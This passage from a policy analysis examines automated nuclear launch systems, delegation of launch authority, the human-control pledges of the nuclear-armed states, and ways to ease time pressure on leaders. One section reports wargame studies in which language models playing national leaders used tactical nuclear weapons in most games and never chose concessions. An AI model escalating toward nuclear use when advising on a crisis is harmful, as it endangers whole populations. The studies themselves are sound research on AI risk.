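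If B can disable the launcher, it may have the opposite effect. Adding a launcher to a sound human command system should not make retaliation less likely, but replacing the human system with one can. Suppose A has let its airborne command posts and other backups decay, so that without the launcher its people would retaliate only 20 percent of the time. If B has a 70 percent chance of disabling the launcher in a first strike, r, the chance of retaliation, is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 percent. B's expected loss from striking first would be about 33, less than before A automated anything.

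B might also want to disable the launcher without starting a nuclear war, simply because it is afraid of a mistaken launch. An attempt makes B safer if

t < k × m ÷ (1 − m)

where m is the chance that the launcher fires by mistake during the crisis if B leaves it alone, k is the chance that the attempt works, and t is the chance that the attempt sets the launcher off. If m is 5 percent and k is 70 percent, t has to be below about 3.7 percent. B might accept that risk with a level 4 launcher as long as no nuclear weapon had exploded, although cutting A's links would meet one of the launcher's two conditions for firing. With a level 5 launcher that treats blinded sensors as a sign of attack, the attempt would probably be too dangerous.

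B's leaders might try anyway. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, most teams with a way into the enemy's command system planned to use it. A hidden way in may also close as soon as A updates its software, so B has a reason to use it early.

B's other choice is to automate its own response. It has little reason to do so if its submarines are likely to survive an attack, or if A's launcher fires only after nuclear explosions, since B then largely controls whether that launcher fires. The pressure to automate is greatest when A's launcher fires on warning and B's weapons are easy to destroy, because a mistaken launch could then destroy most of B's forces within half an hour. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that states are more likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear for their ability to strike back.

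A's conventional forces could create the same fear. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that swarms of reconnaissance drones, and software that sifts radar and satellite data, could soon make mobile missile launchers much easier to find. A state that depends on those launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

Suppose two states, A and B, both automate retaliation, and each state's system has a 0.1 percent yearly risk of launching by mistake. The risk that at least one launches by mistake is about 0.2 percent a year, but automating the second side changes the consequences of a mistake more than its likelihood. If only A has automated and it fires a single missile in error, B's leaders can hear A's explanation and may decide not to retaliate, even after losing a city. If B has also automated launch on warning,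 its missiles will have left before A can explain.

### A conventional strike meets an automated rule

Suppose A and B are on the third day of a conventional war. One of A's radars guides its air defences and also warns of nuclear attack, an example of entanglement. A has switched on a level 5 launcher, which normally fires only if satellites and radar both detect missiles heading for A. A's engineers knew that an enemy might destroy the radar first, so they allowed the launcher to fire on satellite detection alone if the enemy has just destroyed the radar.

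| Time | Event | What the launcher does | What a person could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | B destroys the radar with a conventional missile to clear a path for its bombers | Records the radar as lost to attack | Ask B about the strike, and check whether B has hit any other warning sites |
| 20 minutes | B fires twelve conventional ballistic missiles at an air base near A's silos | Receives the satellite data and applies the exception | Notice that twelve missiles could not destroy the silos |
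| 22 minutes | B's missiles are still climbing | Selects the response to an attack on the silos and sends the order | Wait, or prepare a conventional response |
| 30 minutes | B's missiles hit the air base, and no nuclear weapon explodes | A's nuclear missiles are already in flight | Conclude that the attack was conventional |

Every part of the system works correctly. The satellites detect real missiles, the radar really is gone, and the launcher follows its rule. Yet A starts a nuclear war over an attack on an air base, when eight more minutes would have shown that the warheads were conventional. Frightened officers could make the same mistake, but they could also wait, ask or order a smaller response.

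Removing the exception would prevent this disaster, but B could then stop the launcher from firing by destroying one radar. A launcher that learned its criteria from examples might fail similarly even without a written exception. For example, according to the Arms Control Association, warning software trained on thousands of simulated all-out surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of a nuclear attack.

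People in B also had a chance to prevent the war. Military planners normally check whether a target has a nuclear role. The Arms Control Association worries that planning software with poor code or faulty data might give too little weight to the danger of striking such a target and recommend it anyway. If the weapons are also partly autonomous, the people overseeing the software and those overseeing the weapons may each assume that the other group has checked.

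### Speed and the flash crash

*When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) examines autonomous weapons that could fight faster than people can follow. A state that expects to lose such a war very quickly has a stronger reason to strike first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also thought the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation, although they expected some kinds of automation to give leaders more time.

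AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, staff have little time to check whether a radar also serves a nuclear command system. Nuclear forces do not need this speed, according to the same article, because their targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. That is a good reason not to automate nuclear launch, but fast conventional attacks could still provoke one, for example by hitting such a radar.

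Whether a crisis grows depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, not on speed alone. Suppose sides A and B each answer any rise in the other's alert level with a rise g times as large. If A raises its alert level, B responds, and A then responds to B with a rise g² times its original one. If g is 0.8, each of A's increases is 64 percent of the one before, and the crisis settles down. If g is 1.2, each is 44 percent larger than the one before, and after seven cycles the increase is about 13 times the original. Leaders have a week to notice this growth if people complete one cycle a day, but only seven minutes if software completes one a minute.

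Writers who fear such a "flash war" often compare it to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the market regulators' report, an automated program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of them and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

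The comparison is fair in one respect, because each program did what its owner had designed it to do and the damage came from how the programs interacted. The owners had run such programs in live markets for years and were still surprised. A and B could not test their systems against each other before a war, and according to AI Frontiers, the first encounter between opposing military AI systems is likely to happen in a real crisis.

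But the flash crash is a better model for automated alerts, cyber operations and drone fighting than for nuclear launch, because trading programs respond to one another thousands of times a minute, while a nuclear launcher may fire only once. It is also too reassuring as a model of nuclear war. The exchange had the authority to pause trading, and regulators and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No one has the authority to pause a war between two states or the ability to undo a nuclear explosion.

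A crisis could also move too fast for people even if they still have full control of their weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

### Ending a war once it has begun

To end a nuclear war, somebody on each side has to order a halt, the forces have to obey, and each side has to believe that the other has stopped. Automation makes all of this harder. If A's leaders are dead, B has nobody to negotiate with, and even B's surrender would not stop A's launcher unless engineers had programmed it to stop in that case. If A's president is alive and offers a ceasefire, he has to convince B that the launcher is off, which would be as hard as it was to prove that it was on.

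One useful effect of a level 4 launcher is that it gives B a reason to spare A's leaders and their communication links, because it fires only if those leaders lose contact with their forces. B will need the leaders and the links to negotiate an end to the war. The launcher no longer gives B this reason if B thinks it can destroy the launcher as well.

The size of the automated response also affects B's incentive to stop. If A holds some weapons back, its leaders can bargain with them, because B can still save its remaining cities by stopping. A launcher that fires everything at once leaves B with much less to save. Engineers could program a small first salvo followed by a pause in which people take over, but A built the level 4 launcher for a war in which those people may be dead.

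Planners would also have little research to draw on. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that strategists have written relatively little about ending a nuclear war after limited use. They think this gap may partly explain why language models, which learn from such writing, escalate so readily in simulated crises.

### Language models in simulated crises

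The best-known of these simulations is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The two sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

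At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Each model used them in a smaller share of its own games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. In 76 percent of the games, a model at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The 95 percent in King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is instead the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures.

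All-out attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and GPT-5.2 reached that level twice through simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

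Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline. It won 75 percent of those with one, because it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons as defeat approached. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises.

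The rules of the game rewarded escalation because the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Escalation was therefore a good strategy for winning, whatever a model's disposition toward using nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that official nuclear threats, which models also learn from, exaggerate how willing governments are to carry them out. They conclude that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

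Before Payne's study, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reported that all five language models in a simulation escalated. Since Payne's study, researchers have tested newer models with different methods. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, about 380,000 times in all. On questions about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

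This conflicts with Payne less than it seems to, because Jensen and colleagues count single answers and Payne counts whole games. His two-player games lasted about 16 turns, so each involved about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent. That is only half of Payne's figure. The rewards for escalation and the build-up of hostility from turn to turn may explain much of the rest.

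The answers also depended on details that should not matter. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models choose the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English-language runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched most of the time in every language. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed states played by AI, and write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they don't know the answer to the title's question.

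None of these models interpreted sensor data, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often a purpose-built launcher would fire. A launcher with fixed rules would also respond the same way to the same data every time. The experiments are more relevant to a language model that advises a president or suggests a response. Even for that use, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is safe to rely on.

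A useful test of an automated launch system would feed it simulated sensor data from a range of scenarios, including conventional strikes and the destruction of radars, and count the mistaken launches. Researchers could also connect simulations of both sides' systems and look for cases in which one side's alert sets off the other's. The second test would be realistic only if both governments shared their launch rules, which neither is likely to do.

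## Which states have reason to delegate, and what they have pledged

Governments keep their launch rules secret, but outsiders can see where a state puts its weapons, what its officials say they fear and what it has written into law. A state should be most tempted to delegate when its weapons are easy to destroy and its leader is easy to kill and trusts nobody else to retaliate. Most nuclear-armed states have at least one of these problems, and several have at some point arranged to retaliate without a new decision from the leader.

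### The United States

The United States has 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, but it keeps more than half of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines. It can launch the silo missiles on warning of an attack, but officially does not depend on doing so. It has less reason to automate retaliation than any other state with silos because of its submarines, airborne command posts and long line of presidential successors.

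American presidents have delegated launch authority before. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they could not reach him. According to records published by the National Security Archive, the instructions in force in 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. President Johnson's advisers considered the instructions dangerous, and in October 1968 he approved new ones. These allowed a smaller response, directed it only at the attacker, and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

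The old instructions combined levels 2 and 3 on the scale of delegation, because a commander had to judge whether the conditions held but had little say in what followed. They also show how badly a response chosen in advance can fit events. If a stray Soviet missile had killed the president, the plan would have called for attacking China as well. Any such instructions that exist today are secret.

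The current American promise of human control over nuclear weapons began rather casually. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials "had bigger fish to fry". The second Trump administration repeated the promise in 2026.

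The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to bring AI into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), two American analysts of military AI, write that this is "taking a back seat" to using AI in planning, intelligence and office work.

### Russia

Russia has about half of its deployed strategic warheads on land-based missiles, roughly twice the American share. Its largest silo missiles can carry up to ten warheads each, which makes them valuable targets and gives Russia a reason to launch them before an attack arrives. Other land-based missiles are on road-mobile launchers, and about a dozen submarines carry much of the rest of the force.

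Russian officials have worried for decades that American missiles, conventional as well as nuclear, might kill the leadership or cut its links to the forces. Under the nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024, he may use nuclear weapons if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, or that a large number of aircraft, drones or cruise missiles are crossing its border. He may also use them after an attack on state or military sites that would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Turning these permissions into instructions for a machine would be alarming, because conventional weapons could meet all of the conditions.

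Something close to the second condition happened in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. An earlier doctrine with a similar clause was in force then, but Putin did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia's warning system has also had gaps in peacetime. The country's old warning satellites had failed by the beginning of 2015, and it did not launch the first of a new type until that November, so for most of the year it had only ground radars.

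Perimeter, which Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, is designed to retaliate even after a decapitation strike. Ford describes a system that would launch all of Moscow's remaining nuclear weapons if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and its computer lost contact with the General Staff. In *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman instead describes a few duty officers in a deep bunker who stand between the sensors and the launch, which would make Perimeter closer to level 2 than to level 4. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and Ford believes it still is.

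For years Moscow made no public promise comparable to the American one, but it came a little closer in May 2026, in a report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes Russia's assurance that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". The Russian report also calls this approach an "immutable constant". But a "decisive role" is much vaguer than human involvement in every critical step, and Russia could reasonably claim that Perimeter already complies, since people have to switch it on.

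### China

For most of its nuclear history, China expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. It had few missiles, stored most warheads separately, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is still official policy, but China's nuclear forces have changed. In 2021, researchers studying satellite images found three new fields with about 320 missile silos. The Pentagon estimated in its 2025 report on the Chinese military that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of them.

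The same report describes a Chinese launch-on-warning posture called "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. If Chinese crews needed seven minutes to transmit the order and launch, as the Americans do, China's leaders would have about 19 of the 30 minutes left to assess the warning, convene and decide, which is tight but not a reason to remove people from the process.

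Beijing may want the silos partly to make a disarming attack take too many warheads, so they do not necessarily mean that it plans to launch on warning. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of 320 silos would need 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States deploys, and would still have to find China's mobile launchers and submarines. China's investment in warning satellites suggests that it also wants the option to fire from the silos before an incoming attack hits them. Its planners would see this as consistent with its no-first-use promise because the enemy would already have launched, but if the alarm were false, China would be striking first.

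China's rules on launch authority could either discourage or encourage delegation. According to AI Frontiers, its "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves the authority to launch for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Such a leader is unlikely to want to share his authority with a machine while he is alive. But a system that depends on one man also invites a decapitation strike, and China has no known arrangement for predelegation.

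In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Biden both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had worked toward this for about two years. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, does not call it an agreement, but he told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting counts as a win in arms control with China. McGuire added that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

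### North Korea

North Korea has a small arsenal on mobile launchers, no submarine force sure to survive an attack, and a ruler whose enemies openly plan to kill him. In 2017, South Korea set up a special forces unit to attack the North's leadership. American and South Korean strikes on a few command bunkers might leave the launchers intact but nobody to order a launch.

North Korea's law on nuclear forces, adopted on 8 September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to "the operation plan decided in advance". Its targets are to include the enemy's command and the place from which the attack came.

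North Korea's law does not mention a machine, though journalists often describe it as a dead hand. "Automatically" could mean that officers must carry out a prepared plan without waiting for permission, which would combine predelegation with a pre-selected response. That arrangement is also cheaper and would be the easiest for North Korea to put in place. Automated launch on warning would need missile-warning satellites or long-range radars much better than any North Korea is known to have. North Korea could build a cruder device that fired if it detected explosions and lost contact with Kim.

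The trigger is in some ways more worrying than the word "automatically". The law requires only that an attack put the command system in danger. The attack need not be nuclear, and Kim need not be dead or out of contact. The law also permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leaders, nuclear or not, is approaching. By these standards, an American cyberattack meant to stop a missile test, or a conventional strike on a communications bunker, might be enough. By contrast, a level 4 system of the kind described earlier would respond only after nuclear explosions.

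In 2023 North Korea wrote the policy of building up its nuclear forces into its constitution. After the war that killed Iran's supreme leader began, Financial Express reported a further amendment on an "automatic" nuclear response. The amendment makes the threat more prominent but doesn't establish what would carry it out. Kim has good reason to leave that unclear, because if his enemies believe that killing him would set off a nuclear attack, he gets much of the benefit of a dead hand whether or not he has built one.

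### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have less time to respond to an incoming missile than any other pair of nuclear rivals. For most of their nuclear history, they have avoided having to act within that time. Both are thought to have kept many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and a state that must assemble its weapons before using them cannot launch on warning. India is moving away from this practice as it puts missiles on submarines and in sealed canisters, where warhead and missile can stay together.

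India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to retaliate massively if attacked, so it must ensure that somebody survives to give the order. Normally only a political council led by the prime minister can authorise a nuclear strike. In January 2003 the cabinet's security committee announced that it had approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities", but did not identify who was in those chains. The no-first-use promise is not entirely firm, since Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said in 2019 that its future would depend on circumstances.

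Pakistan has smaller conventional forces than India and refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Its Nasr missile, which has a range of 60 to 70 km, is meant for use against invading Indian troops. The missile has to be close to the front, where India could overrun it or jam its communications, and this creates pressure for predelegation, or giving field commanders permission to fire in advance of a crisis. Pakistani officials insist that a national authority led by the prime minister would keep control, and there is no good evidence that they have given commanders this permission.

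In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes and came down 124 km inside Pakistan. A second sensor would not have exposed the mistake, because the missile and its course were real. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and the government protested and waited for an explanation. An automated Pakistani launcher that treated an incoming missile as an attack might have fired before India realized its mistake.

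Neither government appears to have published a pledge on AI and nuclear launch as specific as those of the Western nuclear powers. This is probably due more to secrecy and a dislike of outside rules than to a plan to automate. Their missiles could arrive too quickly for leaders to make a considered decision to launch on warning, so both governments have better reasons to protect their weapons and successor leaders than to speed up their response.

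### Britain and France

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Since the 1990s it has kept its missiles at several days' notice to fire. None of them is in a silo, so Britain does not need to fire before an attack ends. The danger is that an attack could destroy the government in London, and the prime minister's letters of last resort tell submarine commanders what to do in that case. Because the crew can also launch without a code from London, Britain relies on its officers' discipline, rather than the locks other states use, to prevent an unauthorized launch.

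France closed its only field of land-based missiles in 1996 and now carries its nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft. The president alone can order a launch. France keeps its arrangements for his death or absence secret, but it too has a submarine that could wait before retaliating.

Both governments, which together have about 96 strategic launchers by Kimball's count, have promised to keep people in control. They give up little by doing so, because an automated launch on warning would not save any submarine that was already hidden.

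| State | Most likely to survive an attack | Launch posture | Known delegation | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines | Able to launch on warning; does not rely on it | Cold War predelegation; present rules secret | Detailed pledge and a statute |
| Russia | Submarines, mobile missiles | Able to launch on warning | Perimeter | General assurance in 2026 |
| China | Mobile missiles, submarines, some silos | Moving towards launch on warning | None known | Shared sentence with the United States |
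| North Korea | Mobile missiles | Reserves first use | "Automatic" strike under a prior plan | No pledge known |
| India | Mobile missiles, submarines | No first use | Alternate chains of command | No specific pledge known |
| Pakistan | Mobile missiles | Reserves first use | None confirmed | No specific pledge known |
| Britain | Submarines | Days' notice to fire | Letters of last resort | Detailed pledge |
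| France | Submarines | No need to launch on warning | Arrangements secret | Detailed pledge |

Israel is missing from the table because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and so publishes no launch policy.

### What the pledges permit

In the 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on starting or stopping nuclear use. In a joint working paper the same year, which Kimball quotes, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in every critical step of "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Britain's defence ministry went further in one respect, committing the country in its 2022 strategy for military AI to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.

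All of these rule out level 5, automated launch on warning, in which a machine would determine on its own whether an attack was under way and execute the response without human involvement. Lowther and McGiffin might answer that a president who had chosen the response and switched the system on had made the decision. That would satisfy a promise about deciding, but the three Western governments have also promised a human role in "informing" and "executing" the decision. A choice made months before an attack would not give people either role during it.

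The sentence that Biden and Xi shared is weaker because it concerns only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". AI Frontiers presents it as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, which is more than the two leaders said. A government seeking a way around it could claim that a human controls the decision when he activates a dead hand. This reading is strained for level 5, where the activating leader cannot know whether an attack will ever come. It is a little less strained for level 4, where the leader has at least decided what should happen if nuclear weapons explode on his territory and he is gone. Still, on any ordinary reading, a machine that fires after everyone in authority is dead is not under human control.

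A promise of human control allows Level 2, because an officer with predelegated authority is human, even if he is frightened and has lost contact with his capital. The American wording refers to decisions by the president, but a president could decide in advance to let commanders act. Only the word "political" in Britain's pledge seems to rule out predelegation, and British ministers evidently do not think that the letters of last resort violate it. Even if the prime minister who wrote the letter were dead, the submarine captain would be carrying out a politician's instruction.

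Level 3 also satisfies the pledges, because a human is in the loop even if a president has chosen a response beforehand and only has to press a button to confirm that the attack fits the description. None of the pledges requires that the human have enough time, understand how the software reached its assessment, or have another source of information.

Experience with conventional weapons suggests that a human in the loop might do very little. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American system for identifying targets, could approve 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. In another account he cites, operators agreed with the software in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Ford says he cannot judge whether it is fair to criticize the operators, who may simply have been doing their jobs well. But a system that worked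 this way would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop even if the human approved its recommendations without thinking.

The latest American wording may be slightly looser than the original. Kimball quotes the American report for the 2026 NPT conference, in which the government says it will retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". This omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The old wording required a person at each critical step, whereas one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The drafters may only have been shortening the sentence, and nobody has said that the policy has changed.

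### Legal force

These pledges are political statements that a government can withdraw. The closest thing to a law is Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It sets out a policy that the use of AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (quoted by Kimball). This requirement would exclude automated launch, but a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several colleagues introduced a bill to bar the government from spending money on a system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

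An attempt to extend the American promise to other countries was also scaled back. In early 2023, the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI proposed that governments keep human control over nuclear decisions. Kimball points out that the published version omits this proposal.

Most of the world's governments want nuclear-armed states to go further. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists this demand as the first operative paragraph. In a later paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously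 initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported in November that the earlier committee vote was 115 to 8. The United Nations record lists Russia, North Korea, France and Israel among the Assembly opponents, and the United States also voted no. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

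Opposing the resolution does not mean that a state wants to automate launch. France and the United States had already promised not to. The resolution covers much more than the launch decision. It opens by reaffirming that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons, demands oversight of whole command systems, and presses governments to publish doctrine they prefer to keep secret. A government that relies on nuclear weapons could object to any of these points. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

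On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Checking compliance

Nobody can yet verify a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, even if a binding treaty required it. Kimball, who wants the five largest nuclear powers to freeze their numbers of strategic launchers, can argue that satellites would reveal cheating because missile silos are large enough to see from above. Satellites could not see a launch program, which is stored as a computer file. Inspecting the equipment would not settle the question either, because the same computers, cables and transmitters could carry a human order or a machine's. An inspector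 who saw a person at a console could not know whether the software could later launch without a human order.

No state is likely to show inspectors its launch software, and seeing it would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to know who held the launch codes, what sealed instructions officers had received, and whether an apparently separate system could send the same launch order. Predelegation may consist of one letter in a safe, which makes it even harder to detect than an automated system.

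Governments have done little to make the promises more precise. Kimball complains that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks about what keeping a human in the loop means in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For now, each government has to judge its rivals' promises by whether those rivals have good reasons to keep them.

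### Would a leader give up control?

According to AI Frontiers, leaders have their own reasons to keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would be the most important decision of their lives, and politicians are confident in their own judgement. A democratic leader who proposed to hand the decision to a machine would probably lose office. The article reports that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Autocrats are even less inclined to give power away. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily to keep the decision under human control because neither would ever have considered the alternative. Ford similarly calls their statement "low-hanging fruit".

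The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of what the military wants, but it would probably not publicly request proposals for a dead hand.

The argument is persuasive for leaders who expect to be alive to make the decision, but it overlooks those who expect to be dead. Kim Jong Un extends his control beyond his own death by ordering a strike to follow it, as does a British prime minister by writing a letter of last resort. Leaders have often agreed to let retaliation go ahead without them. The Soviet leadership built Perimeter, Eisenhower gave instructions to his commanders, and India approved its alternate chains of command. As far as anyone knows, leaders have generally not let a machine start retaliation while they were in a position to decide for themselves.

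An autocrat who is reluctant to share power may even prefer to delegate to a machine, if he trusts it more than he trusts his officers. Ford generally doubts that states will automate launch, but says he would "not put anything past the North Koreans".

Others worry that leaders who mean their promises today will break them under pressure. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a speech by Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, who warned that the speed of AI could shorten the time for decisions and leave less room for deliberation in a crisis. Ford sees some logic in autonomous attacks once an all-out nuclear war has begun, and he suspects that by then honoring what Biden and Xi said "might not be considered a high priority".

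A crisis would strain some of these promises more than others, however. In less than a minute, a president can sign an order giving commanders authority to launch. Engineers cannot connect launch software to the sensors, test it and alter the warheads in a week. American warheads would need altering because they currently require a signal of human intent. A state without an automated launcher is therefore likely to break a promise of central control long before it breaks a promise not to let machines launch. The promise about machines is more vulnerable in peacetime, when a government might build the equipment for some other purpose and say it will stay off. Switching it on would then be as quick as signing an order.

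Russia is the hardest case because it already has Perimeter. Vaddi and McGuire's interview is introduced as an explanation of why the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". The claim about the United States is easy to accept. Russia certainly has more to fear, because it depends more on silos, its warning satellites have been unreliable, and its political system concentrates power in one man.

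Russia's nuclear weapons are hard to destroy. Suppose an attack eliminated every silo, every submarine and nine tenths of roughly 200 road-mobile missiles. The remaining 20, with up to four warheads each, could deliver as many as 80 nuclear weapons. Russia needs a way to get an order to those launchers if Moscow is destroyed. Officers in a protected bunker could decide whether to give the order, and automatic transmitters could carry it, which is how Hoffman describes Perimeter. Russia therefore has a good reason to automate the delivery of a launch order, but a much weaker reason to automate the decision. North Korea has a stronger case for automating the decision because it has far fewer weapons and no comparable network of command posts. It is also the state whose law would trigger retaliation on the least evidence.

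## Ways to relieve the time pressure without automating launch

A government can help a president who has six minutes to decide by giving him more time or by ensuring that he can still reverse his decision when the time runs out. It also has to plan for his death, a problem that extra minutes would not solve. An alternative to automation is therefore useful if it saves time or fixes a weakness in the chain of command, with drawbacks the state can accept.

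### A launch order that the president can cancel

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". A president who received a warning could order a strike that would begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had taken off at once and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order before the strike began.

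| President's choice after a warning | The warning is false | The attack is real and he survives | The attack is real and kills him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Nuclear war by mistake | He cannot recall the missiles | The missiles have already left |
| Wait without giving an order | Nothing happens | He can retaliate with what is left | A successor must take charge and reach the forces |
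| Order a delayed strike | He cancels it | He can confirm, change or cancel it | Surviving forces carry it out |

A delayed order gives the president somewhat more time to decide. In Blair's timeline of an attack by Russian land-based missiles, the president has to choose by about minute 17 so that the American silo missiles can leave before the first warheads land at about minute 27. A delayed order only has to reach the forces before the command system is hit. If authenticating and transmitting it takes three minutes, he could deliberate until about minute 24. More importantly, he would then have hours to correct a mistake. American launch orders already specify a launch time, so the delay itself would probably not require a new kind of message.

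The order would also reach the submarines while the links still worked, which protects against decapitation as well as haste. But the president has to be alive and able to communicate to give it. If cruise missiles destroyed Washington without warning, retaliation would depend on his successors.

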